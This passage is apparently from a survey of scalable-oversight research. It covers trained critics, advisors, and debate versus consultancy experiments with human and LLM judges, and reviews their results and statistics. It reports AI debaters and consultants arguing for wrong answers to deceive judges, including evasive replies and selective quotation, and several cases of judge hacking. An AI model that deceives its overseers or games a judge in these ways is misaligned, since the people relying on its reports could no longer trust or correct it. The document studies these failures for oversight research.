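These comparisons include the self-critique control that the Phi-4 experiment lacks. On CodeContests, the trained critic beat both alternatives with the same number of revisions, so its comments must have helped. After five rounds of critique and revision, GPT-4o reached 25.5% with the trained critic and 19.5% with the untrained one. Training mainly made the critic's advice less likely to break working programs. Over the five rounds, this happened on 6.3% of problems with the untrained critic and 3.0% with the trained one, while the share of problems with repaired programs rose from 5.2% to 7.9%.

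CodeContests is also the set where the models differed most. Qwen2.5-Coder on its own solved 7.9% of the problems, and GPT-4o solved 20.6%. On the other two sets, the models were within two points of each other. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained critic helped more than the trained one.

Before training, Xie and colleagues also paired critics of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with answer models of each of those sizes, and gave the critics the test results. They conclude that critics less capable than the answer model usually make its programs worse, but their figures give little support for this. In the three pairings with a smaller critic, the number of solved problems changed by −9.09%, 0% and +30%. The counts were probably tiny, since losing one problem out of eleven would produce a 9.09% drop.

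Xi and colleagues tested a wider gap, pairing a 7B critic with a 72B answer model. A critic trained with Xie and colleagues' method raised the answer model's accuracy by only 0.3 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 0.1 on TheoremQA. Its verdicts were correct 79.4% of the time on MATH-500 and 21.1% on TheoremQA. Approving every answer would have scored 79.1% and 21.4%, so the critic was apparently approving nearly all of them. Xi and colleagues argue that a reward based only on the revised answer makes critics either too cautious or too eager to demand changes. They therefore first trained their own critic to give correct verdicts, then rewarded it for both correct verdicts and successful revisions. This critic added 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 2.1 on TheoremQA.

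On TheoremQA, the gain was similar despite the wider gap. The same method added 2.0 points when the answer model had 7 billion parameters, about the same as with the 72B model. On the full MATH test set, it added 12.7 points to the 7B model's score, more than the 72B model gained on MATH-500. The 72B model's smaller gain may partly reflect its higher starting score of 79.1% on MATH-500, compared with 45.7% for the 7B model on MATH.

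For the 7B pair, the researchers also tested whether extra computation could replace the critic. One round of critique and revision scored 58.4% on MATH, while a majority vote over 12 answers from a 7B model trained directly on the problems scored 56.8%. A trained critic can help more than many extra samples, though this critic was no smaller than the answer model.

A critic can give accurate verdicts and still offer little useful advice. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14B model on critiques with correct verdicts, which raised its verdict accuracy on AIME 2025 problems from 71.5% to 78.9%. But an answer model of the same size scored 51.4% with the fine-tuned critic's advice, slightly less than the 52.1% it scored with the original critic's. According to Tang and colleagues, the fine-tuned critics often located an error without explaining how to fix it.

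### Scoring an agent's next step

Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, varied the size of a critic that gives scores instead of written comments. Their agent, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B, repairs bugs in real software by issuing one command after another. At each step it proposes four possible actions. The critic scores each action by estimating how likely the agent is to succeed after taking it, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action. To build the critic, the researchers replaced a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, then trained the model on 80,000 successful and failed attempts.

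They tested critics built from four models on 50 problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs each.

| Model behind the critic | Problems solved | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 16.2% | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2% | 1.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.0% | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.8% | 1.08 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26.8% | 1.08 |

Critics with roughly a tenth of the agent's parameters raised its success rate by four to five points. Generating more options cannot explain this gain, because choosing at random among four proposals is no better than taking the first. The critics did have information that the agent lacked, because the researchers trained the agent only on successful attempts but trained the critics on failures too.

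The effect of the critic's size is less certain. Zainullina and colleagues tuned the training settings for Llama-3.1-70B and reused them for the other three models, which may account for part of its lead. The difference between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-8B is only 1.8 points, close to the margin of error.

The Llama-3.1-70B critic also raised GPT-4o's success rate from 22.0% to 27.2%, although the critic's training data included no attempts by GPT-4o. With both agents, the critic gave failed attempts higher scores on average when its scores had guided the choice of actions. This is a mild form of judge hacking, and it arose without further training of the agent.

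### Advice before the answer

The 2025 paper *How to Train Your Advisor* describes a small model that advises a stronger model before it answers and learns from the stronger model's task results. Because the advice comes before the answer, a second attempt cannot explain any gain. Developers can train the advisor with a cheap answer model and then use it with a more capable one.

Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *AdviSD*, trained Qwen3-8B to advise Gemini and Claude models before each response in tasks that use software tools. The advisor can also stay silent. On tasks unlike those in its training, it raised average scores by 2.7 to 3.6 points over the same models working alone. Advisors trained with one company's model also transferred to the other's.

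Advice helps a stronger model only if it changes what the model does. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, an agent searches for flights reliably but guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. Advice to look up the number fixes the error, while more detailed advice about the search changes nothing. They therefore trained the advisor mainly on corrections at points where its original advice had clearly changed its own prediction of the stronger model's response. This worked 2.5 to 4.9 points better than training on the same number of randomly chosen corrections.

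## Judges who cannot see the source text or the image

When experimenters hide information from the judge, it can be at a disadvantage even if it is a better model than the debaters.

### Pixels from a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits drawn in white on black. Both debaters see the whole image. One claims the true digit and the other a false one, and they take turns revealing single white pixels. The judge is a small neural network that sees only the revealed pixels, four or six in all. The debater whose digit the judge rates as more likely wins. The debaters are search programs that try 10,000 continuations against the judge before each move, which approximates perfect play.

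The judge had learned to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, and was correct 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won 85.2% of games with four pixels and 88.9% with six. The dishonest debater could pick whichever of the nine false digits worked best on each image.

These results depend on the liar announcing its digit at the start. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won only 59.7% of games with four pixels and 74.4% with six, because the liar could change its lie to suit the pixels already revealed. The rules also favoured some lies. A 5 was easy to pass off as an 8, probably because the honest debater could not reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

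Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, who argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each debater may reveal one pixel in the whole game. In informal play, the researchers found that one pixel is enough, because a debater can state a pixel's colour without revealing it. If the statement is false, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win, so an opponent who does nothing concedes that it is true.

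Comparing the MNIST debaters with random pixels is a weak test, since one agent choosing pixels alone might help the judge as much as two opponents do. A 2026 successor to the experiment compared debate with a single agent. It divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. In open consultancy, one agent named what the image showed and picked all four cells. In debate, an opponent picked two of them to undermine the agent's claim. The images were of digits, clothing, and animals and vehicles, each in an original version and in one without the simplest visual cues.

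When the judge was trained only on random cells, the agent's claim was right more often under debate than under consultancy on all six sets of images, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points. Most of that advantage came from judge hacking by the consultant. The harder it searched for cells that would persuade the judge, the more often it found a false claim that the judge would accept, which lowered its accuracy by 3.1 to 22.8 points compared with showing random cells. The opponent in a debate prevented most of this loss, but debate was never much better than averaging the judge's opinion over every possible choice of four cells.

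The advantage disappeared once the judge had trained on the cells that each protocol produced. A judge that could also see the claims identified 94.4% of the digits under consultancy and at most 94.1% under debate. An ideal choice of four cells would have let even the untrained judge recognise about 99%, so there was still room for improvement. The earlier gain therefore came largely from the judge's failure to allow for how an interested party selects evidence.

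### Debates about stories

Randomly chosen evidence is unusually helpful with images, whereas four random sentences from a story will rarely answer a question about its plot. Most later experiments use stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues used in their sandwiching trial.

The people who wrote the QuALITY questions had read the whole story, and they gave each question four possible answers. Other readers answered the questions either with unlimited time or after 45 seconds with the text. Debate researchers mostly keep the questions that the untimed readers got right and the timed readers got wrong. They pair the right answer with the best "distractor", the wrong answer that readers found most tempting. Most of the stories are old science fiction, so a judge is unlikely to know the plot or guess it from general knowledge.

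In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to search a full story and judge questions about it. Fourteen experienced writers had argued for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three short quotations. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments.

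About half the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, the workers scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions, so quotations helped but adding arguments did not. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had stopped using them because they found them misleading.

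Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer had replied to the other. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of rebuttals. Sixteen judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. When they saw only the quotations from both rounds, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also saw the arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, the judges gave 4.9 right verdicts for every wrong one, both with and without the arguments.

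Both studies were demanding tests of debate because the judges could look things up in the story, and the arguments had to improve on quotations that people who knew the story had already chosen.

### How an opponent exposes a selective quotation

One question from the two-turn study shows what a rebuttal could do for a judge who cannot read the story. The question is about the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying a group of people to its masters' planet. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, while the wrong answer replaces the masters with the bounty hunters pursuing the passengers.

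The writer defending the wrong answer accurately quotes the ship begging a passenger not to hurt himself, because its masters will be displeased if he arrives damaged. The writer adds that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, so the masters are probably bounty hunters. The writer defending the right answer quotes the same lines, which fit both answers. At this point, a judge who cannot read the story has little basis for choosing between them.

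The rebuttal then supplies the missing passage, in which the ship tells the passengers, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you". The judge can see from this one sentence that the masters have a different motive. The rebuttal also points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Quotations can't prove this, but the other side could disprove it by quoting a single mention. If they don't, the judge has a reason to believe the claim, as with the undisputed pixel in the cat-and-dog game.

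In its rebuttal, the other side calls the ship a trap and quotes a line comparing the passengers to rabbits in a snare. This shows that the masters want captives, but not that they are bounty hunters.

In assigned consultancy, a consultant defending the wrong answer would leave out the line about questioning and examining. The judge could ask what the masters want, but if the reply quoted nothing useful, the judge could not tell whether the story had no useful passage or the consultant was withholding one.

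### Human debaters helped and GPT-4 debaters did not

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the whole story from the judge. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The judge saw the question and two answers, read the opening statements, and could then comment and ask questions for as many rounds as needed. Each debater could write 750 characters per round, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The software highlighted quotations from the story so that the judge knew they were word for word. A consultant got twice the space, so the total per round was the same as in a debate.

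Judges stated a probability for each answer and tried to maximise a score:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who assigns 80% probability to the right answer after two extra rounds scores −0.42, while one who assigns it 20% scores −2.42. A judge who says 50–50 at the start scores −1. The formula rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story.

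The researchers also ran both protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. The judges were always people.

| Debaters | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | New quotation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Debate | 154 | 84% | 362 characters |
| Human | Assigned consultancy | 96 | 74% | 402 characters |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 127 characters |
| GPT-4 | Assigned consultancy | 76 | 80% | 169 characters |

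With human debaters, debate was 10 points better than consultancy and took an average of 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0. Judges' average score was above −1 only in human debate. In the other three conditions, they would have scored higher by answering 50–50 immediately.

Human consultants who had to defend the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was worse at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can spot a badly told lie but never quite lose their doubts about an honest but weak consultant. In GPT-4's debates, 35% of the quoted text was repeated, compared with 3% in human debates. Good results for GPT-4 consultancy are therefore weak evidence that it would be safe to rely on a single, more skilled model.

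The evidence for the 10-point gain is moderate. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers introduced consultancy four months after they started collecting debates, when some of the participants had changed. The gain doesn't contradict the earlier null results, because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with a fixed set of quotations chosen for both answers, while Michael and colleagues compared two advocates with one, who was lying half the time.

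With no opponent to point out the key evidence, judges in human consultancy often failed to get it out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of their mistaken verdicts. In debate, the most common problem was that the honest debater overlooked important evidence, which contributed to 46% of the mistakes. Each percentage is based on only about 25 mistakes. Michael and colleagues expect more capable models to overlook less evidence as debaters and hide more as consultants, which should make debate work better and consultancy work worse.

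### Choosing the most persuasive arguments

In a 2023 progress update from the AI company Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan described an attempt to train better AI debaters on QuALITY using reinforcement learning, with a single round of arguments and no human judges. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, report that this training did not significantly increase judge accuracy.

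Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made their debaters more persuasive without training them. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a debater writes N versions of an argument and a separate model picks the best. That model, GPT-4-Turbo, has not read the story. It reads each version beside a placeholder reply ("My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong") and estimates the probability that the debater's answer is correct. The version with the highest estimate is used in the debate. This selection needs no answer key and favors persuasive arguments equally for right and wrong answers.

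Debates last three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. The debaters write at the same time, then see each other's arguments. They mark their quotations, and software checks whether each one matches the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees each quotation labelled as verified or unverified and is told to trust only the verified ones. A verified quotation appears in the story, but the debater may still use it unfairly.

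Khan and colleagues also measured how well judges did with only the question and the two answers (the naive baseline) and with the full story (the expert baseline). The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, with N set to 16.

| What the judge has | LLM judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
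| Full story | 92.5% | about 89% or higher |

Debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between an LLM judge that knows nothing about the story and one that has read it. The human results come from 21 judges and 47 questions, except for the naive baseline, which used a separate set of 24, and the expert figure, which is estimated from the QuALITY readers. Discarding human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence leaves 65% of the questions and raises accuracy to 94%.

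A judge who always agrees with the consultant will score exactly 50%. Arnesen and colleagues point out that GPT-4-Turbo, the LLM judge, agreed with the strongest consultants in this experiment more than 90% of the time. Much of debate's 22-point lead over consultancy therefore reflects how readily this judge agrees with a consultant who argues unopposed.

To compare debaters of different skill, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 versions of four models and gave each an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. The ratings predict how often debater 1 will beat debater 2:

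win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

GPT-4-Turbo with 16 samples had a rating of 141, and Claude 2.1 with one sample was fixed at 0, which implies that GPT-4-Turbo would win 69% of their debates. Higher-rated debaters gained more from being assigned the right answer, so the judge was more accurate when two copies of a higher-rated debater argued against each other. With consultants, the effect was reversed, because selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending the truth, so they had more room to improve at deception.

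That is evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the debaters can quote the text. The evidence is weaker for the most capable debaters, because Arnesen and colleagues consider the direction of the trend ambiguous there. Part of the trend may also come from stronger debaters reading the text better. They used more verified quotations and invented fewer, which would help a judge even if nobody were lying.

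Judges who cannot see the story also need some skill to use the help they are given. GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level of debater skill. Better judges gained little from consultancy but a good deal from debate.

A small replication suggests that the basic result doesn't depend on selecting persuasive arguments. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the published code on 40 questions with one sample per argument. As judge, GPT-4-Turbo answered 16 correctly with no help, 33 after a debate and 34 when it could read the story. It answered 39 correctly after hearing a consultant argue for the right answer and 13 after hearing one argue for the wrong answer, an average of 65%. With so few questions, each figure has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points.

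### Training debaters against a judge

Arnesen and colleagues trained a debater, Llama3-8B, that was far smaller than its judge, GPT-4-Turbo. The debater's only advantage was that it could read the story. An unmodified GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants were trained. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from the two previous studies, which made it more accurate and less overconfident.

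The debater first learned from transcripts of earlier debates and then practised against itself for two rounds of speeches. At each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played the debate to the end from both. The reward r for a speech was the judge's average final confidence in the debater's side. Ordinary preference training would record only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference to set how strongly the model should prefer speech A to speech B:

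target preference for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r_A − r_B)))

If the judge ends up 70% confident after speech A and 50% after speech B, the target is about 80%. If the two speeches do equally well, the target is 50%, and the model learns to favour neither.

After training, the debater won 67% of its debates against the other versions of itself, up from 31%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 points on 433 questions, although neither the judge's verdicts nor the debater's rewards during training relied on the correct answers. The researchers trained consultants in the same way. The judge then sided with them about half the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

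Training also changed how much the models quoted the story. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words as before. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first. GPT-4o, which had taken no part in the training, ranked the same debaters almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was 0.51. Consultants had apparently learned some tricks that worked only on the judge they trained against, a form of judge hacking.

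To find out why debate did better, Arnesen and colleagues built two more baselines from the consultants' speeches. In "ensembled" consultancy, the judge rates a speech for each answer separately and the researchers average the two results. In "double" consultancy, the judge reads the speeches for both answers together, but neither consultant has seen the other's speech.

| Protocol | Both sides heard | Side by side | Speakers can reply | Judge accuracy |
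|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | No | No | No | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Yes | No | No | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Yes | Yes | No | 75% |
| Debate | Yes | Yes | Yes | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, and seven of those points come from hearing both sides. The other two could come from the debaters' replies to each other or from better habits learned in debate training. Replies are the less likely explanation, because judges were just as accurate after a single round, when no reply was possible.

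### Finding evidence or judging arguments

The 2018 proposal relies on debaters refuting each other, but in the QuALITY experiments the judge seems to gain more from the passages the debaters find than from their reasoning about those passages.

Using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest when the debaters could give only arguments, higher with arguments and quotations, and highest with quotations alone. Explanations in the debaters' own words helped the side that was wrong. The researchers kept them in the main experiment because people find such debates more natural to read. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

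LLM judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly worse after that. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, although questions should have let them steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. In 67% of the cases where human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often because it had missed a line that would have settled the matter.

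On this evidence, a QuALITY debate is largely a search of the story by two agents with opposite interests. The judge compares what they find, which takes some judgment but is much easier than following a long proof or finding a subtle bug in a program.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges did better with human debaters than with human consultants, even though the debaters revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). The number of quotations therefore doesn't fully explain how well judges do. Having an opponent improves the choice of passages, and may also make unquoted claims more believable, because the other side could have challenged them. Parrish and colleagues could not have detected an improved choice of passages, since their baseline already included quotations from both sides.

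There is a good case for studying judges who lack information, because people who oversee AI systems will often be in this position, for example when a model draws on thousands of pages of records or on scientific papers that they have never seen. Debaters who can settle a question using 3.5% of a story might also be able to settle one about a body of text too large for anyone to read. The design also lets researchers use the best available model as the judge, so a failure is less likely to mean that the judge couldn't follow the debate. Long stories contain enough ambiguous lines to support a wrong answer, whereas in mathematics, models assigned a wrong answer often concede, which makes the judge look better than it is.

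The stories resemble only some of those situations, because they are short and software can check every quotation for the judge. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct. They suggest that simulators or experimental data might serve the same purpose in mathematics and physics. Knowledge a model absorbed in training is harder to check, because there may be no source to quote.

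Khan and colleagues also tried debate with nothing hidden from the judge before they settled on QuALITY. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate did worse than simpler ways of answering on nine of ten sets of questions, all except TruthfulQA. When GPT-4 debated before a weaker judge, Claude 2, the judge did no better on tasks such as the MMLU exam questions than it had alone. The researchers thought Claude 2 might be too poor at weighing arguments, and noted that a judge who can see the whole question can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge. These were preliminary trials with 2023 models, and Kenton and colleagues soon made the comparison more systematically, across tasks with and without a hidden text.

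## Google DeepMind's 2024 test of four judges on nine tasks

The experiments on hidden texts did not show whether debate helps a judge who can see everything but is less skilled than the debaters. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the same debaters and judges on tasks with a hidden text and on tasks without one. They adapted most of their prompts from Khan and colleagues, so the style of debate was similar to that of the earlier QuALITY study.

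### Three groups of tasks

Every question in the nine tasks has one right and one wrong answer to choose from.

In three "extractive" tasks, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see. One task uses QuALITY, and another uses BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. A model could answer some of the BoolQ questions from general knowledge. The third task uses GPQA's science questions and gives the debaters an expert's explanation of the right answer, so a debater assigned the wrong answer has to find support for it in a text that explains the right one.

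Software checks the debaters' quotations against the text, as in the QuALITY study. One BoolQ question asks whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The dishonest debater quotes the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct meets another duct, and argues that the cystic duct is therefore part of it. The honest debater quotes the same sentence to show that the two ducts are separate. The software marked the dishonest debater's quotation as unverified because it left out some words.

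In five "closed" tasks, no information is hidden from the judge. Three of them use MMLU's exam questions, GPQA's questions without the explanations, and TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. The other two, GSM8K and PrOntoQA, test reasoning. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and the judge chooses between two short programs, only one of which computes the right number. PrOntoQA gives a list of made-up facts and rules, and the judge chooses between a valid chain of reasoning from them and a copy with "is" and "is not" swapped.

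The last task, MMMU, has college-level questions with images, which everyone can see.

### One debater and four judges

Gemini Pro 1.5 did all the arguing in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Of these, only Pro 1.5 could process images, so on MMMU the judge and the debaters were equally capable.

Debates lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, using up to 150 words each. For each turn, the debater wrote four versions and Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive. The judge read the transcript and chose an answer without writing out any reasoning.

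Assigned consultancy also lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask the consultant questions. In one session, the consultant had to argue that an AI first beat a professional at the board game Go in 1996, when the right answer was 2016. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant replied that such details might be in "less accessible archives" and then mentioned a program called Handtalk, but named no opponent. The judge asked again, got another evasive reply and chose 2016. The judge questioned the consultant well, but it was Pro 1.5, a model as capable as the consultant.

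Kenton and colleagues compared both protocols with direct answering. On the extractive tasks, they also had the judge answer with access to the text. To test whether a difference between two protocols could be due to chance, they randomly swapped the protocols' results on individual questions and recalculated the difference, 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the observed one.

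### Debate compared with direct answering

The table shows whether debate made each judge more accurate than it was when answering alone.

| Judge | Hidden text (three tasks) | Nothing hidden (five text tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No improvement | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | More accurate | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | More accurate | Less accurate |

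On MMMU, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). Debate beat assigned consultancy in all three groups of tasks.

All four judges did best on the extractive tasks when they could read the text themselves. Even Gemma 7B did better reading the text than judging a debate about it between two copies of a much stronger model. Debate is therefore a substitute for reading the source, useful when the source is too long or too technical for the judge, which was not the case for any of these texts.

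The results for Pro 1.5 are the clearest evidence that the task matters separately from the capability gap. As judge, it was exactly as capable as the debaters in both columns of the table, so a difference in skill can't explain why debate helped it when the text was hidden and hurt it when nothing was. On the extractive tasks, the debaters helped by giving it information it lacked.

### What four judges can show

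Kenton and colleagues attribute the results on closed tasks to the strength of the judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to gain much from a debate, and that results from Pro 1.5 reveal little about scalable oversight because it was as capable as the debaters. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges, and debate helped them little or not at all.

This suggests that debate helps judges who can follow the arguments but are less capable than the debaters. If so, the benefit would rise and then fall as judges improve. Four judges are too few to establish this pattern, and its peak rests on a single result, with a p-value of 0.037. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the standard correction for multiple comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.0125 with four judges. GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 were also about equally good judges. Only one of them met the 0.05 threshold,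 but that doesn't show that debate affected them differently.

The lower end of the curve is also hard to interpret because the debater was always Pro 1.5, so the weakest judge had the widest gap. Gemma 7B could have failed because it is a poor judge of any debate or because the gap was too wide. Its results with hidden texts favour the first explanation. It had no access to the source in those tasks, so a few accurate quotations should have been enough to improve on guesswork, yet it gained nothing. Having Gemma 7B judge debates between weaker models would have been a better test. Kenton and colleagues did vary the debaters in a later experiment, but with the two Gemini models as judges.

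The result for Pro 1.5, the strongest judge, agrees with Khan and colleagues' preliminary trials, in which GPT-4 usually judged less accurately after hearing two copies of itself debate. A judge that can already solve most of the questions has little to learn from debaters of equal ability, and half the arguments it hears are for the wrong answer.

A reader of the forum post about the study asked whether the judges might have memorised some of the questions in training, in which case debate could not help. One of the researchers replied that the team had probably not checked this in depth, but that memorisation could not be the main cause because no method came close to 100% accuracy.

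Kenton and colleagues suspected that debate might beat direct answering if the judges had some training in judging debates, since ordinary fine-tuning prepares models to answer questions but not to weigh opposing arguments. A forum post, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, describes a test of this idea on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong options, so that one debater could argue for it and the other for the correct answer. GPT-3.5 judges fine-tuned on debates between copies of GPT-4o did better than "blind" judges fine-tuned on the questions alone.

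When the judge was the same model as the debaters, GPT-4o mini seemed to benefit from debate, GPT-3.5 did not, and the result for GPT-4o was not significant. GPT-4o mini's apparent gain does not fit well with the rule that debate needs a capability gap. A commenter worried that judges trained on GPT-4o's debates might do worse with other debaters only because their debates looked unfamiliar, which would make stronger debaters seem more helpful than they are.

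All these comparisons treat the gap between weaker and stronger models as a difference in general ability. Later tests with newer models, described in *When does debate help a weak judge*, instead measured whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Refutations that the judge missed

Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed-task debates in which Pro 1.5 had chosen the wrong answer, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA.

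On PrOntoQA, 11 of the 12 mistakes were logical errors by the judge, and the honest debater argued badly only once. In many of these debates, the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge failed to act on it. Irving and colleagues anticipated in 2018 that a lie could be easy to refute and still win if the judge can't tell that the refutation is sound.

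The PrOntoQA result is surprising because the task looks ideal for debate. The false option explicitly contradicts the stated facts, and an opponent can point to the exact line. This judge was also as capable as the debater who had found the flaw. One possible reason is that the debaters could reason before each speech, out of the judge's view, while the judge had to answer immediately.

The TruthfulQA mistakes had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that made its answer correct. Two came from poor arguments by the honest debater, two from the judge considering only part of the question, and one from faulty logic. The last involved a question that could not be settled without an outside source. Better debaters could do little to prevent the mistakes on ambiguous questions, because both sides were partly right.

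These mistakes differ from those in the QuALITY experiments, where human judges most often went wrong because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. When the judge can't see the text, the usual remedy is a better search for evidence. On PrOntoQA, the transcript already contained the evidence, and the judge needed to reason better about it.

### Changes that made no difference

Kenton and colleagues varied several details of the protocols and found few effects.

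- **Length:** Judges were as accurate after one round as after three.
- **Order of speaking:** Letting the debaters take turns, so that the second could reply to the first in the same round, made no significant difference.
- **Selection of arguments:** Judges did about as well when each debater wrote one version of its speech as when Pro 1.5 chose the best of four.
- **Examples:** Showing the judge six solved examples brought no overall gain. In three tasks, Gemma 7B stopped giving usable answers, perhaps because the prompts had become too long.
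- **Written reasoning:** Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict had no significant effect or made it worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning may distract it from the better reasoning of the debaters.

Judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position, and this bias was stronger in debates than in the other protocols. Randomising whether the right answer came first or second kept the bias from distorting average accuracy.

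The first two results matter most for the theory behind debate. In a single simultaneous round, neither side has seen the other's argument, so neither can refute it. If accuracy is the same after three rounds, the judge gains nothing measurable from the replies. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that the 2018 proposal predicts a benefit from extra turns only for problems complex enough to need them, and these questions may be too simple. The debaters had also not been trained to debate, so they may have used the later rounds badly. Kenton and colleagues call the result a mildly negative sign.

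Choosing the most persuasive of N speeches made debaters more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. Training debaters to win may have the same effect, since best-of-N selection is a stand-in for training that uses less compute.

### Stronger debaters helped mainly when the text was hidden

To examine persuasiveness more closely, Kenton and colleagues held one-round debates among five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Pro 1.0, Pro 1.5, and Pro 1.5 with the best of four speeches. They calculated Elo ratings from 512 pairings, which were spread equally over the tasks and judged by Pro 1.5. Their formula divides the difference in ratings by 500, while Khan and colleagues divided it by 400. A 100-point lead therefore predicts a 61% win rate under Kenton's formula and 64% under Khan's, so the ratings are not directly comparable.

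Every debater did better when it argued for the right answer. Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found a slight trend in that direction on the extractive tasks, where a text was hidden from the judge, and no clear trend on the closed tasks, where nothing was hidden. Debaters with higher ratings also made the judge more accurate on the extractive tasks, but on the closed tasks both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less. Choosing the best of four speeches raised Pro 1.5's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy.

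Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge depends more on the debaters' statements when it can't see the text.

The ratings may not measure argument quality alone. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than would be expected from its general ability, and the researchers speculate that judges give higher ratings to writing by models from their own family.

### Letting the consultant choose its side

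In assigned consultancy and debate, half of the arguments are for answers the model would not have given. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to what a chatbot does in ordinary use. In open debate, one debater (the protagonist) chooses an answer, and the other argues for the opposite one.

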